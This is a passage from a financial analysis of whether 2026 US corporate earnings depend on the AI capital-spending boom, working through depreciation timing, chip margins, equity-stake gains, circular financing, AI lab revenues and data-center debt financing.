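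The median company's growth of 12% beat the 9% that analysts had expected for the second quarter and is healthy by ordinary standards. But the gap between the index and the median widened from 4 points to 14.

Some of the 493 companies outside the Magnificent Seven also profit from AI, including Broadcom, Micron and Sandisk. Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026) reported that data centers were giving industrial companies and utilities a large boost too, and expected weaker consumer spending and fading tax stimulus to hurt other companies. The breadth of profits shows that many companies would still be profitable in a chip slump, but it is weaker evidence that the index's earnings could hold up.

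### How much of the new profit has to last?

Snider's figures for January to June could mean that shares became cheaper or more expensive, depending on how much of the rise in expected earnings lasts. Suppose the companies in an index had expected earnings of $100 in January, and investors paid 22 times that, or $2,200. By June the price is $2,420 and expected earnings are $115. If the extra $15 is permanent, the P/E has fallen to 21 and shares have become cheaper. If none of it lasts, investors are paying 24.2 times sustainable earnings and shares have become more expensive. If $10 of it lasts, investors are still paying 22 times sustainable earnings, so the valuation is unchanged.

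The "earnings-driven" rally made shares cheaper only if at least two-thirds of the new profit was permanent, and the division of returns can't show whether it was. The argument works well against people who think investors have bid up the P/E, but it begs the question against Berezin because it assumes that the earnings are sound, which he disputes. Zhao's observation that investors punish earnings misses has the same limit, because investors who care intensely about next quarter's profit can still be wrong about profits three years away.

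Two of Snider's colleagues at Goldman, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, agreed in July that recent gains were more "earnings-driven" than "valuation-driven", and that the risk of a pure valuation bubble seemed lower than in the late 1990s. But they thought the risk of an earnings bubble might be growing, because the investment boom was producing many of the profits that justified the share prices.

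Wilson and Chang also compared what AI companies are worth with what AI might earn, a test similar to Oppenheimer's. In their baseline estimate, the extra profits that US companies could make from AI were worth about $9 trillion in today's money. AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in market value since November 2022, $8 trillion of it in the previous seven months. Not all of that gain is due to AI, since the hyperscalers' older businesses have grown too, and the $9 trillion would be higher if AI spread faster or raised productivity more. Wilson and Chang thought the two figures could still be reconciled, but only on "increasingly optimistic assumptions". Their estimate is rough, but unlike the forward P/E, it doesn't depend on analysts' forecasts being right.

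Most of the firms that defend these prices have a financial interest in them. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earn fees when companies sell shares and investors trade them. ClearBridge, J.P. Morgan Asset Management and Thrivent manage money partly invested in the shares they defended, and Alpine Macro sells investment advice. The pessimists also have products to sell, and Goldman published Wilson and Chang's doubts alongside Snider's confidence, so commercial motives can't explain everything. Those motives are still a reason to give more weight to these firms' concessions.

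Snider answered the earnings-bubble argument in September by saying that such a bubble means profits are about to collapse, which Goldman did not expect, as 樊 reports. He expected the use of AI models and the demand for computing power to keep rising through 2027, and the US economy was growing at about 3%. Profit growth would slow without turning into a slump, according to International Business Times' *There Is Talk In The Markets About An 'Earnings Bubble.'* (2026). He forecast that the S&P 500 would rise 14% over the next year, to about 8,700, mainly because of earnings. At the start of 2026, he had correctly predicted that strong profits would outweigh higher oil prices and interest rates.

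But Snider's definition is narrower than Higgins's, which requires only that earnings be far above a sustainable level. Goldman acknowledged that the pace of growth suggested profits might be above a sustainable level, according to 金融界's *高盛策略师淡化美企“盈利泡沫”担忧 料标普500指数一年内升至8,700点* (2026), though Snider's team expected a gradual slowdown.

Profits can return to a sustainable level without falling. Suppose they are 20% too high and the sustainable level rises by 7% a year, about the average growth rate since 1985. If profits stood still, the sustainable level would catch up in less than three years. In early December, however, Goldman forecast earnings growth of about 30% for 2026, 18% for 2027 and 11% for 2028, excluding gains on investments, according to 东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026). If the sustainable level kept rising by only 7% a year, the 20% excess would grow to about 37% by the end of 2028.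 Goldman's forecast is therefore reassuring only if AI makes companies permanently more profitable.

Goldman's December forecast for S&P 500 earnings in 2028 was also cautious, at $460 a share, about 8% below the analysts' average of $499. This was partly because Goldman expected chipmakers' profit margins to narrow, a mild version of what Joshi had predicted. Even a slowdown this gentle could cost investors money. If earnings grew by 11% but the P/E slipped from 21 to 18 because investors no longer expected faster growth, share prices would fall by about 5%.

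## How far profits depend on AI spending itself

Snider and Berezin both think AI spending produces a large part of US profit growth, but they disagree about what happens to profits once the spending stops rising. In May 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that S&P 500 earnings would grow 24% that year, with roughly half of that growth, or about 12 percentage points, coming from companies that supply the AI build-out. It expected higher productivity from using AI to add only 0.4 points in 2026 and 1.5 points in 2027.

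### Profit now, cost later

A chipmaker books its whole profit on a chip when it makes the sale. The buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, deducting part of it from profit each year as depreciation. The S&P 500 contains both kinds of company, so its earnings include the seller's profit before most of the buyer's cost.

In this example, data center owners spend $100 billion on equipment every year. Their suppliers keep $55 billion of this as profit and spend the rest on wages, materials and other costs. The owners write off each year's purchases over five years, at $20 billion a year. The table shows the effect on profits in billions of dollars, before tax and before any revenue from AI customers.

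| Year | Suppliers' profit | Buyers' depreciation | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +55 | −20 | +35 |
| 2 | +55 | −40 | +15 |
| 3 | +55 | −60 | −5 |
| 4 | +55 | −80 | −25 |
| 5 | +55 | −100 | −45 |

Buyers spend as much in the fifth year as in the first, and suppliers earn the same margin, but the effect on profits has fallen by $80 billion, to −$45 billion. It stays at that level because old purchases then drop out of the accounts as fast as new ones enter.

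Together, the two groups pay out $45 billion a year in cash from the start, or $225 billion over the five years, but they report a combined loss of only $25 billion. The buyers still have the other $200 billion on their books as equipment and have not yet charged it against profit.

AI could still make money. The two groups together would break even if AI customers paid the $45 billion each year on top of the cost of running the data centers. The buyers alone would need $100 billion.

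With a five-year life, annual depreciation equals average spending over the last five years. The example therefore reduces to one line:

combined effect = supplier margin × this year's spending − average spending over the last five years

At a margin of 55%, the build-out adds to combined profits only while this year's spending is more than about 1.8 times the five-year average.

### If spending grows, levels off or falls

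The next table compares level spending with spending that doubles every year and with spending that stays at $100 billion for three years and then halves. The figures are again the combined effect on profits in billions of dollars.

| Year | Doubles every year | Stays level | Halves in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +35 | +35 | +35 |
| 2 | +50 | +15 | +15 |
| 3 | +80 | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | +140 | −25 | −42.5 |
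| 5 | +260 | −45 | −52.5 |

When spending halves, suppliers lose half their profit at once, while buyers are still writing off what they bought during the boom. The effect then shrinks as buyers finish writing off the old equipment, reaching −22.5 in year eight.

Profits can suffer even while spending grows. In this example, spending has to grow by about 44% a year indefinitely to keep the combined effect above zero. At 30% growth, the boom would still look healthy, but depreciation would eventually exceed the suppliers' profits.

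S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts the capital spending of five hyperscalers at $1.1 trillion over the past five years. Goldman reported in May that analysts expected $754 billion in 2026. That is a little more than twice the five-year average, so at a 55% margin the real build-out was still adding to combined profits before any AI revenue.

But 55% is probably too high for the whole supply chain. Chip companies' net margins were a record 41% in June, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *The AI Capex Boom's Hidden Tax on S&P 500 Profitability*. That is about 48% before tax if tax takes 15% of profit, and construction firms presumably have lower margins. With a 48% margin, spending would have to be about 2.1 times its five-year average, which is roughly what it was.

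This estimate is crude because buildings last much longer than five years, which slows depreciation, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Suppliers such as TSMC and Samsung are also outside the S&P 500, so their profits don't count toward the index's earnings. Still, the estimate suggests that the build-out needed either faster growth or substantial AI revenue to keep lifting index earnings.

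S&P Global also found that the ratio of capital spending to depreciation had passed its peaks in earlier cycles, including the dotcom boom. A high ratio means that buyers have yet to charge much of their spending against profit. If every purchase had a five-year life, $1.1 trillion of spending would produce about $220 billion of depreciation a year. The further $5.3 trillion that analysts expect by 2030 would raise this to more than $1 trillion a year. The true figure would be lower because companies depreciate buildings over much longer than five years.

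Goldman's estimate that suppliers provide half of earnings growth leaves out depreciation, which reduces the profits of the companies buying the equipment. AI spending therefore contributes less than half of index earnings growth on net, but that contribution is also more fragile, because the depreciation would continue if the suppliers' sales fell.

### What Goldman expects when the boost fades

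Goldman's December forecast of 11% earnings growth in 2028 assumes a mild version of this slowdown. Snider's team assumed that chip margins would narrow slightly, the boost from AI spending would fade gradually, and earnings outside AI infrastructure would keep growing solidly, 东方财富网 reports. The team warned that a sharp drop in spending, or a return of chip margins to their historical average, would do more damage. The published accounts of the note give no figure for that damage.

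Other analysts also expected a gradual slowdown. They forecast that the earnings of companies that benefit from AI capital spending would grow by 106% in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 26% in 2028. The growth rates fall quickly, but together they imply profits four times as high in 2028 as in 2025:

2.06 × 1.54 × 1.26 ≈ 4.0

Even this "slowdown" requires suppliers to keep all the profit they gained in the boom and add to it. Nvidia accounts for 21% of the index's expected earnings growth in 2028, and Broadcom for another 9%.

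Goldman's earnings forecast for 2028 is about 8% below the analysts' average. By the bank's count, earnings over the past 35 years have typically come in 5–10% below what analysts expected two years earlier, so it had allowed for an ordinary forecasting error but hardly for a bust.

A September estimate comes closer to describing a bust. According to 吳承岳's *高盛：AI投資撐起半數美股獲利* (2026), Snider's team calculated that S&P 500 earnings could be about 10% lower in an adverse scenario where chip prices fell, whether because AI investment cooled, supply grew or technology improved. A 10% loss would cut Goldman's forecast for 2027 earnings growth from 18% to about 6%. That would badly disappoint investors who had bought shares expecting 18%, but profits would still be higher than in 2026.

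A year earlier, Goldman had considered a harsher case, in which hyperscalers cut capital spending back to its 2022 level. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost sales would equal 30% of the $1 trillion in sales growth that Goldman expected from S&P 500 companies in 2026. At a 41% net margin, that $300 billion would mean roughly $120 billion of lost profit. Spending has since grown greatly, so a return to the 2022 level would now eliminate much more profit.

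Lower profits could also reduce what investors pay for each dollar of them. Goldman's strategists estimated in December that a P/E of 17 would be fair if return on equity, or profit relative to shareholders' capital, fell from its unusually high level to its ten-year average, according to 中金在线's *高盛：2028年盈利担忧正在压制估值* (2026). In May the P/E had been about 21. A fall from 21 to 17, together with a 10% loss of earnings, would lower share prices by about 27%:

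0.90 × 17 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.73

Goldman did not forecast this combination, and the P/E had already begun to fall by December. But the result, calculated only from Goldman's numbers, is close to the 30–40% drop that BCA's pessimists had warned of.

The timing of a slowdown depends on how much spending rises each year, because suppliers' profits grow only when their sales do. In May analysts expected hyperscalers' capital spending to rise by about $340 billion in 2026 and $150 billion in 2027. Spending would still have reached a record in 2027, but the yearly increase would have more than halved. By November Goldman was more optimistic, expecting global AI investment to grow from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, with the largest yearly increase relative to GDP in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).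 On that forecast, the boost to profit growth would start to weaken in the second half of 2027, even if nobody cut spending.

### Will chip margins last?

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. Net income was about 56% of revenue, though it can include gains on investments as well as profit from chips. Revenue had grown 42% in two quarters, from $81.6 billion by NeoFeed's figures.

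With margins this wide, small changes in price matter. If Nvidia had sold the same chips for 10% less, its revenue would have been $11.6 billion lower and its costs unchanged. Assuming tax takes a sixth of profit, its net income would have fallen by about 15%. If its net margin had been 41%, the chip industry's figure in June, it would have earned about $47 billion, 27% less than it did.

Nvidia disputes that its prices depend on scarcity. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2024 that rivals' chips would be too expensive even if they were free, because the chip is only part of the cost of running a data center. A faster processor does more work with the same building and electricity, so a customer can reasonably pay a lot for it. This argument is plausible as long as Nvidia's lead lasts, but it doesn't apply to memory makers, whose products are much easier to replace with a competitor's.

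Memory chips have become important for the S&P 500. Before the second-quarter results, Goldman expected Nvidia and Micron to supply about 40% of the index's earnings growth, though Nvidia made up 8% of the index and Micron only 1%. Investors were reluctant to pay full price for Micron's new profits. Goldman's industry analysts expected chip supply to stay tight until the end of 2027, according to 知叙's *高盛策略师警告，AI投资热对美股盈利推动明年将逐步减弱* (2026), so Joshi's prediction about margins may not be tested for more than a year.

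When share prices rise in line with earnings, investors are treating the new earnings as lasting, even though the P/E hasn't changed. Wilson and Chang, the Goldman Sachs researchers who saw a growing risk of an earnings bubble, thought the market might be overestimating how long suppliers' earnings would last beyond the next two or three years. Their concern fits the timing example, in which profits look best early in the boom.

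Lower chip prices would also raise buyers' profits, but slowly. In the example with level spending, a 30% fall in equipment prices in year six immediately cuts suppliers' profit from $55 billion to $25 billion. Buyers save $30 billion in cash that year, but their depreciation falls by only $6 billion, so the combined effect on profits worsens from −$45 billion to −$69 billion. It then improves by $6 billion a year, returning to −$45 billion in year ten.

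High chip margins are therefore mostly a transfer from buyers to suppliers. If those margins fell and the buyers kept the savings, total profit would not be permanently reduced. But Lichtenberg reports that one of Joshi's scenarios for AI is competition so intense that prices collapse and consumers get most of the benefit. In that case, suppliers would lose their margins and the hyperscalers would pass their savings on to consumers.

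### How long does the equipment last?

Nobody has used the latest AI chips for five years, so companies have to estimate how long the chips will be useful. A longer assumed life lowers depreciation and raises profit without changing the cash a company has spent. The table, in billions of dollars, repeats the level-spending example with three assumed lives.

| Year | 3-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
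|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +22 | +35 | +38 |
| 2 | −12 | +15 | +22 |
| 3 | −45 | −5 | +5 |
| 4 | −45 | −25 | −12 |
| 5 | −45 | −45 | −28 |
| 6 | −45 | −45 | −45 |

The assumed life of the chips makes a very large difference in the third year but none in the sixth. A company that assumes too long a life postpones its costs, and it can keep doing so only while its spending grows. If the chips become useless after three years, the company will eventually have to write off their remaining book value and replace them sooner than it planned.

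Meta and Amazon have changed their estimates of how long their equipment will last in opposite directions. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the estimated life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, and told investors that this would lower its depreciation that year by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, saying that AI was speeding up technological change, and expected this to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion. Their equipment may differ, but two well-informed buyers of similar machines evidently reached different conclusions about the same trend.

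Burry estimated in November 2025 that hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, or nearly $60 billion a year. Nvidia replied that its customers write off its chips over four to six years because the chips have lasted that long in practice, and that processors it released in 2020 were still busy. That evidence is relevant, but it comes from a shortage, when customers will rent almost any working chip. Old processors could lose their value quickly once newer ones are easy to get. Like chip margins, the accuracy of Burry's estimate therefore depends partly on how long the shortage lasts.

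Depreciation is already becoming a burden, even with the useful lives that companies have chosen for their assets. According to figures that AdvisorAnalyst took from Goldman, hyperscalers' depreciation and amortization (a similar charge for assets such as software) will rise from 7% of their revenue in 2022 to 12% by 2027. For a company that would otherwise earn $30 of operating profit on every $100 of revenue, an extra $5 of depreciation would cut that profit by a sixth. The increase is publicly known, so analysts presumably include it in their forecasts, but Burry claims that the true increase is larger.

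### Gains on stakes in AI companies

Amazon's $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 did not come from selling goods or cloud services. Gains like this can distort earnings growth two years in a row. If a company's stake rises in value from $40 billion to $60 billion in one year, it may have to report $20 billion of extra profit. If the stake's value then stays the same for a year, there is no new gain, and earnings drop by $20 billion although the company has lost nothing.

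The effect on the S&P 500's growth was large in 2026. The table sets Lamont's first-quarter figures beside several from Goldman.

| Growth in S&P 500 earnings | With gains on stakes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 28% | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 51% | 31% |
| Forecast for 2026 | 36% | about 30% |
| Forecast for 2027 | 11% | 18% |

The 31% comes from *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026), and the higher forecasts for 2026 come from Times of Oman's *S&P 500 earnings growth projected to slow to 11% in 2027* (2026). Other differences in method between the two reports may account for part of each gap.

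With the gains included, growth appears to fall from 36% to 11%. Without them, it slows from about 30% to 18%, which is still a marked slowdown. People who expect an earnings bust can easily read too much into the larger drop, and optimists can do the same with the 51%.

Goldman's forecasts allow a rough estimate of the gains. It expects earnings to grow 11% in 2028 to $460 a share, which implies about $414 in 2027. Earnings for 2026 would then be $373 if growth in 2027 is 11%, or $351 if it is 18%. The $22 difference would be about 6% of reported earnings for 2026.

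The companies disclose these gains. Amazon reports them as non-operating income, separate from its operating profit. But the gains could reverse if the AI companies lost value.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

AI suppliers more often take shares in their customers or give them shares, whereas Nortel and Lucent lent their customers money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's processors. At a 55% margin, the chipmaker books $5.5 billion of profit and owns a stake that it values at $10 billion, but its cash has fallen by $4.5 billion, the cost of making the chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker writes off the stake and is left with an overall loss of $4.5 billion.

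The same deal would be sound business if the AI company prospered, but the profit appears long before anyone knows whether it will. The investment also creates demand that might not otherwise exist.

In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI processors, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI would earn the shares in stages as it deployed AMD's chips and AMD's share price rose. AMD said the partnership would bring it tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The shares are in effect a discount, which AMD's existing shareholders fund by owning a smaller part of the company. Accounting rules generally require a supplier to deduct the value of such rights from its revenue, but they use the value on the day of the grant, so the true discount can become much larger than the deduction if the supplier's shares rise.

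Advisor Perspectives' *AI Bear Case* (2026) says deals like AMD's look clever until demand slips, but considers them a reason for caution rather than proof of a bubble. By its count, 87% of revenue comes from customers buying at arm's length, which would leave about 13% as circular. Most of the hyperscalers' AI revenue comes from businesses and consumers who pay for cloud services and software. Nvidia also told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on financing its customers to grow sales.

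The circular share measures how much suppliers are financing their own sales. At 13%, it would be too small to explain the boom in chip profits. But it doesn't capture the broader risk of depending on customers that lose money, because a customer that gets no financing from its suppliers can still be paying them with money raised from investors. OpenAI was reportedly on track to lose around $14 billion in 2026. If investors stopped covering losses like that, it would have to buy less, even from suppliers that had never lent it anything.

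### How large is each effect?

Profits depend on AI spending partly because of how accounting works, and both sides should accept that. How much they depend on it beyond that is determined by how long scarcity, equipment and customers will last.

| Effect | What is arithmetic | What people dispute | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of costs | Level spending eventually turns the early boost into a drag | How much AI customers will pay | From +$35 billion to −$45 billion a year for every $100 billion of annual spending |
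| Growth in suppliers' sales | Their profits stop growing if sales and margins do | When spending will level off | About half of index earnings growth in 2026, before buyers' depreciation |
| Chip margins | Lower prices hurt suppliers at once and help buyers slowly | Whether high margins reflect scarcity or a lasting lead | About 10% of index earnings in Goldman's adverse scenario |
| Equipment lives | A longer life postpones costs | How long AI chips stay useful | Nearly $60 billion a year on Burry's estimate |
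| Gains on stakes | A gain raises growth once and lowers it the next year | Whether the stakes will keep their value | About 6% of index earnings in 2026 |
| Circular financing | Suppliers book profit before the customer has proved itself | How much of the demand is independent | About 13% on Advisor Perspectives' count |

Adding these figures up would count some losses twice. A cut in spending would reduce chip sales and would probably end the shortage that supports chip margins and keeps old processors valuable. It could also lower the value of stakes in AI companies. Goldman's 10% covers only the fall in chip prices, so a bust that also brought lower sales, write-downs and losses on stakes would cost more.

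## Whether AI revenue and finance can sustain the spending

Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at Capital Economics, expects AI investment to shrink in 2028. In a note of November 6, 2026, which Ma covered for Fortune, she put hyperscalers' capital spending at $800 billion in 2026, twice the 2025 figure, and at $1 trillion or more in 2027. Many forecasters expect it to stay above $1 trillion for several years after that. Redwood calculated that annual AI revenue from external customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify this investment.

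She thinks this is possible, but only if AI disrupts businesses and jobs much faster than it has so far. She therefore expects investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10%. Higgins warned in March that demand for AI might be weaker than companies had planned for. Redwood's figures quantify that risk and imply that demand could fall short even if it grows very quickly.

### Where a tenfold increase could come from

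Ma gives Redwood's result but not her working. William Gildea and Azeem Azhar made a similar estimate for the newsletter Exponential View, and Edward Conard (2026) summarizes their steps. They add up what the owners of AI data centers need to collect from customers each year:

required revenue = depreciation + operating costs + (required return × capital in use)

In their high-investment case, the AI buildings and equipment in use in 2030 are worth $3.5 trillion after depreciation. A 15% return on that is $525 billion a year. Adding depreciation and operating costs brings the revenue needed to about $1.3 trillion a year, or 7.4 times current revenue. That implies current revenue of about $176 billion. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

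| Assumption | Revenue needed in 2030 | Multiple of current revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gildea and Azhar's high-investment case | $1.3 trillion | 7.4 |
| Investors accept a 10% return | $1.1 trillion | 6.4 |
| Equipment wears out faster, adding $200 billion of depreciation | $1.5 trillion | 8.5 |
| Companies build only $2 trillion of capital, with costs in proportion | $0.7 trillion | 4.2 |

The revenue target depends most on how much hyperscalers build. If revenue disappoints, they can lower the target by spending less, as Redwood expects them to. This would help the hyperscalers but hurt their suppliers.

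Redwood's multiple may be higher because she assumes more investment or counts less of today's revenue. She counts only revenue from external customers, which leaves out what a company gains from its own AI. Meta, for example, uses AI to sell more advertising, so its spending could pay off without adding much to Redwood's total.

The people and businesses that use AI would have to pay more than $1.3 trillion, because the companies that rent computing power have other costs to cover. Gildea and Azhar estimate that users would have to pay $1.9–2.6 trillion a year. The Economist similarly estimated in November that AI companies might need trillions of dollars of annual revenue by about 2030, according to 臺灣郵報's *《經濟學人》示警AI泡沫若破台灣衝擊恐更大* (2026).

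Falling prices make the target harder to reach. If the price of a given amount of AI work halves by 2030, customers will have to use 20 times as much for revenue to grow tenfold.

### Anthropic is slowing and OpenAI has stalled

Growing tenfold in four years requires growth of about 78% a year, or 15% to 16% a quarter. Anthropic is still growing much faster than that. Its revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

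Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Some slowdown was inevitable, because no company could keep more than doubling its revenue every three months. But the increase also shrank in dollars. Quarterly revenue rose by almost $7 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, which explains less than half of the difference.

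Anthropic's customers look fairly diverse. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that the five largest provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. That is strong evidence of demand, but this rate can't last, because many of those customers had only just begun to buy.

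Growth has been expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit, but its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

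OpenAI's recent figures are worse. At the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that in October the company expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Its revenue had grown by almost 50% between the second and third quarters.

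Annualized revenue is an informal measure that extends a short period's sales over a whole year, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its own. Annualized revenue can also stop growing before quarterly revenue does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion. If OpenAI's sales held steady at $50 billion a year, it would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and could report 25% growth over the third, even though its sales had stopped growing in September.

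Two flat months are not enough to show that demand for AI is weakening. People familiar with OpenAI's finances partly blame the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and competitors have been taking its customers. If those customers are paying Anthropic or Google instead, the industry's revenue may be growing as fast as before. But easy switching keeps prices down, and lower prices would make it harder for every AI company to pay for its computing power.

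In June, Continuum Economics' *AI Boom and Bust?* argued that a bust would probably require the AI labs' revenue growth to slow dramatically, and said there was no sign of this. By December, growth had slowed that much at one of the two largest labs. The two labs' combined third-quarter revenue of about $27 billion is equivalent to $108 billion a year, around 5% of the final bill Gildea and Azhar estimate for 2030. Other companies also sell AI, but the gap is still very large.

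### Cloud sales are accelerating

The hyperscalers' cloud businesses, which rent out computing power and software, have done better than OpenAI. The world spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter, up 55% from $108 billion a year earlier, according to Synergy Research figures in a report by ServerNews, a Russian technology site. At that pace, spending would grow almost sixfold in four more years.

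Sales at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rose 39% to $46 billion, after growing about 37% in the second quarter (ServerNews, *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты*, 2026). Microsoft's Azure was bringing in $133 billion a year (Haranas, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, 2026).

Google Cloud grew the fastest, by 103% to $30.7 billion. But its management called sales of systems built around Google's own AI chips a meaningful contributor to that growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A customer that buys such a system is adding to the AI build-out and still has to find people who will pay to use it.

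A similar problem arises when AI labs rent from hyperscalers. Suppose a business pays an AI company $10, and the AI company pays a cloud provider $15 for computing power. Adding the two sales gives $25 of AI revenue, but only $10 came from someone using AI. Investors supplied the other $5 of the cloud bill. Cloud growth is good evidence that hyperscalers can rent out what they build, but it overstates how much final customers are paying. Much of that growth also has little to do with AI, since businesses use the cloud for ordinary storage and software.

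### Full data centers and long order books

Optimists reply that the industry has too little computing power rather than too much. Sean (2026) finds in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* that all three big cloud providers are short of capacity. Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for computing power at short notice also suggests that supply is tight.

Shortages show that the data centers already built were worth building, but they are weaker evidence about those that will open in 2028. A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, models AI investment as a race and finds that competitors build about 50% more than would be efficient. Hsiao (2026), in *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*, adds that debt and circular shareholdings can turn this excess into a sector-wide bust. Each company has a good reason to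 keep up with its rivals even if all would be better off building less. Companies in a race may therefore overbuild even when they judge their rivals correctly, unlike the shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's study, who overbuilt because they misjudged theirs.

A more favorable reading treats the investment as evidence of future profits. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. They ask how large a productivity boom these companies must be expecting. Managers who know their customers' plans may well have information that outsiders don't. But this inference assumes that the companies are investing because they expect profits, and fear of falling behind competitors would lead to the same spending.

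The optimists also point to order backlogs, the value of signed contracts that suppliers have not yet fulfilled. But a backlog becomes revenue only if the customers can pay. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and its suppliers can count much of this as future sales. The total is about 13 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter.

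Only $70 billion of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed to pay falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic can afford that, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and raised another $81 billion when it went public in November. It can pay the other $825 billion only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money.

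Some orders are also easy to cancel. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, for access to its data centers. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital, an investor's website that cites SpaceX's filing, so at any time SpaceX can be sure of only about $3.75 billion, or 8% of the total.

Other contracts may be much stricter, so we can't judge from this one how firm the average order is. Published totals also depend on what companies include. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that Anthropic's stated commitments exclude another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments. Backlogs make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely, but they offer less protection in later years, when customers will owe most of the money.

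### Where the money comes from

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers with cash from their older businesses. Over ten years they had put an average of about 40% of their cash flow into capital spending, but by March 2026 they were on track to spend nearly all of it, according to UBS's *Has AI capital spending become too much of a good thing?* (2026). That would leave little for dividends, share buybacks or a bad year, and they would have to raise outside money for any spending beyond their cash flow.

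The hyperscalers have also promised much of their future cash. In October The Next Web reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't a forecast for the next few years. But these commitments limit how quickly the companies could cut costs if revenue fell short. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta had already turned negative.

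JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. It also expects them to raise $65 billion through riskier borrowing and $25–35 billion through securities backed by assets such as data centers, according to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026). Together these would equal almost 40% of the $1.4 trillion JPMorgan expects the industry to invest that year, though some of the money is for projects in 2028.

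The bank estimates that new data centers will cost $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031 and require $2.9 trillion in equity, mostly from companies' own cash flow. If lenders supply the rest, they will have to provide an average of over $800 billion a year, about 50% more than in 2027. JPMorgan thinks the debt market is already approaching its limit. An analysis from Advisor Perspectives (2026) also doubts that the hyperscalers' own cash will be enough after 2027. But it expects them to raise the difference from lenders and shareholders, and thinks shortages of power and equipment will slow and prolong the boom rather than end it.

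### Sharma's 5% threshold

Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, argued in September that the AI bubble might pop if the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds "decisively breaches" 5%, Ma reports. That level has been the top of the yield's range since the dotcom era, and the yield almost reached it that month.

Treasury yields matter because other borrowers usually pay higher interest rates than the US government. Sharma expects yields above 5% to reduce hyperscalers' bond sales and make new shares harder to sell. He thinks the economy has become more sensitive to interest rates because US government debt now exceeds 100% of GDP. In an October essay for Foreign Affairs, he added that off-balance-sheet obligations such as leases could increase the hyperscalers' debts by about $3 trillion over ten years, according to the Chinese summary in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026).

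The extra interest alone would not stop the hyperscalers from spending. If rates rose by one percentage point, the roughly $545 billion that JPMorgan expects AI companies to borrow in 2027 would cost them about $5.5 billion more a year, or 0.4% of that year's investment. Sharma's argument is stronger if higher yields make investors unwilling to lend or buy shares at all. That would hurt unprofitable companies much sooner than it would hurt Microsoft.

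OpenAI already shows some of this strain. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by November 6 had raised only about $11 billion. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available cash, the money would last about three years at the current rate. OpenAI therefore needs money less urgently than the trouble with the funding round suggests, but it would have to spend less if investors stayed away for long.

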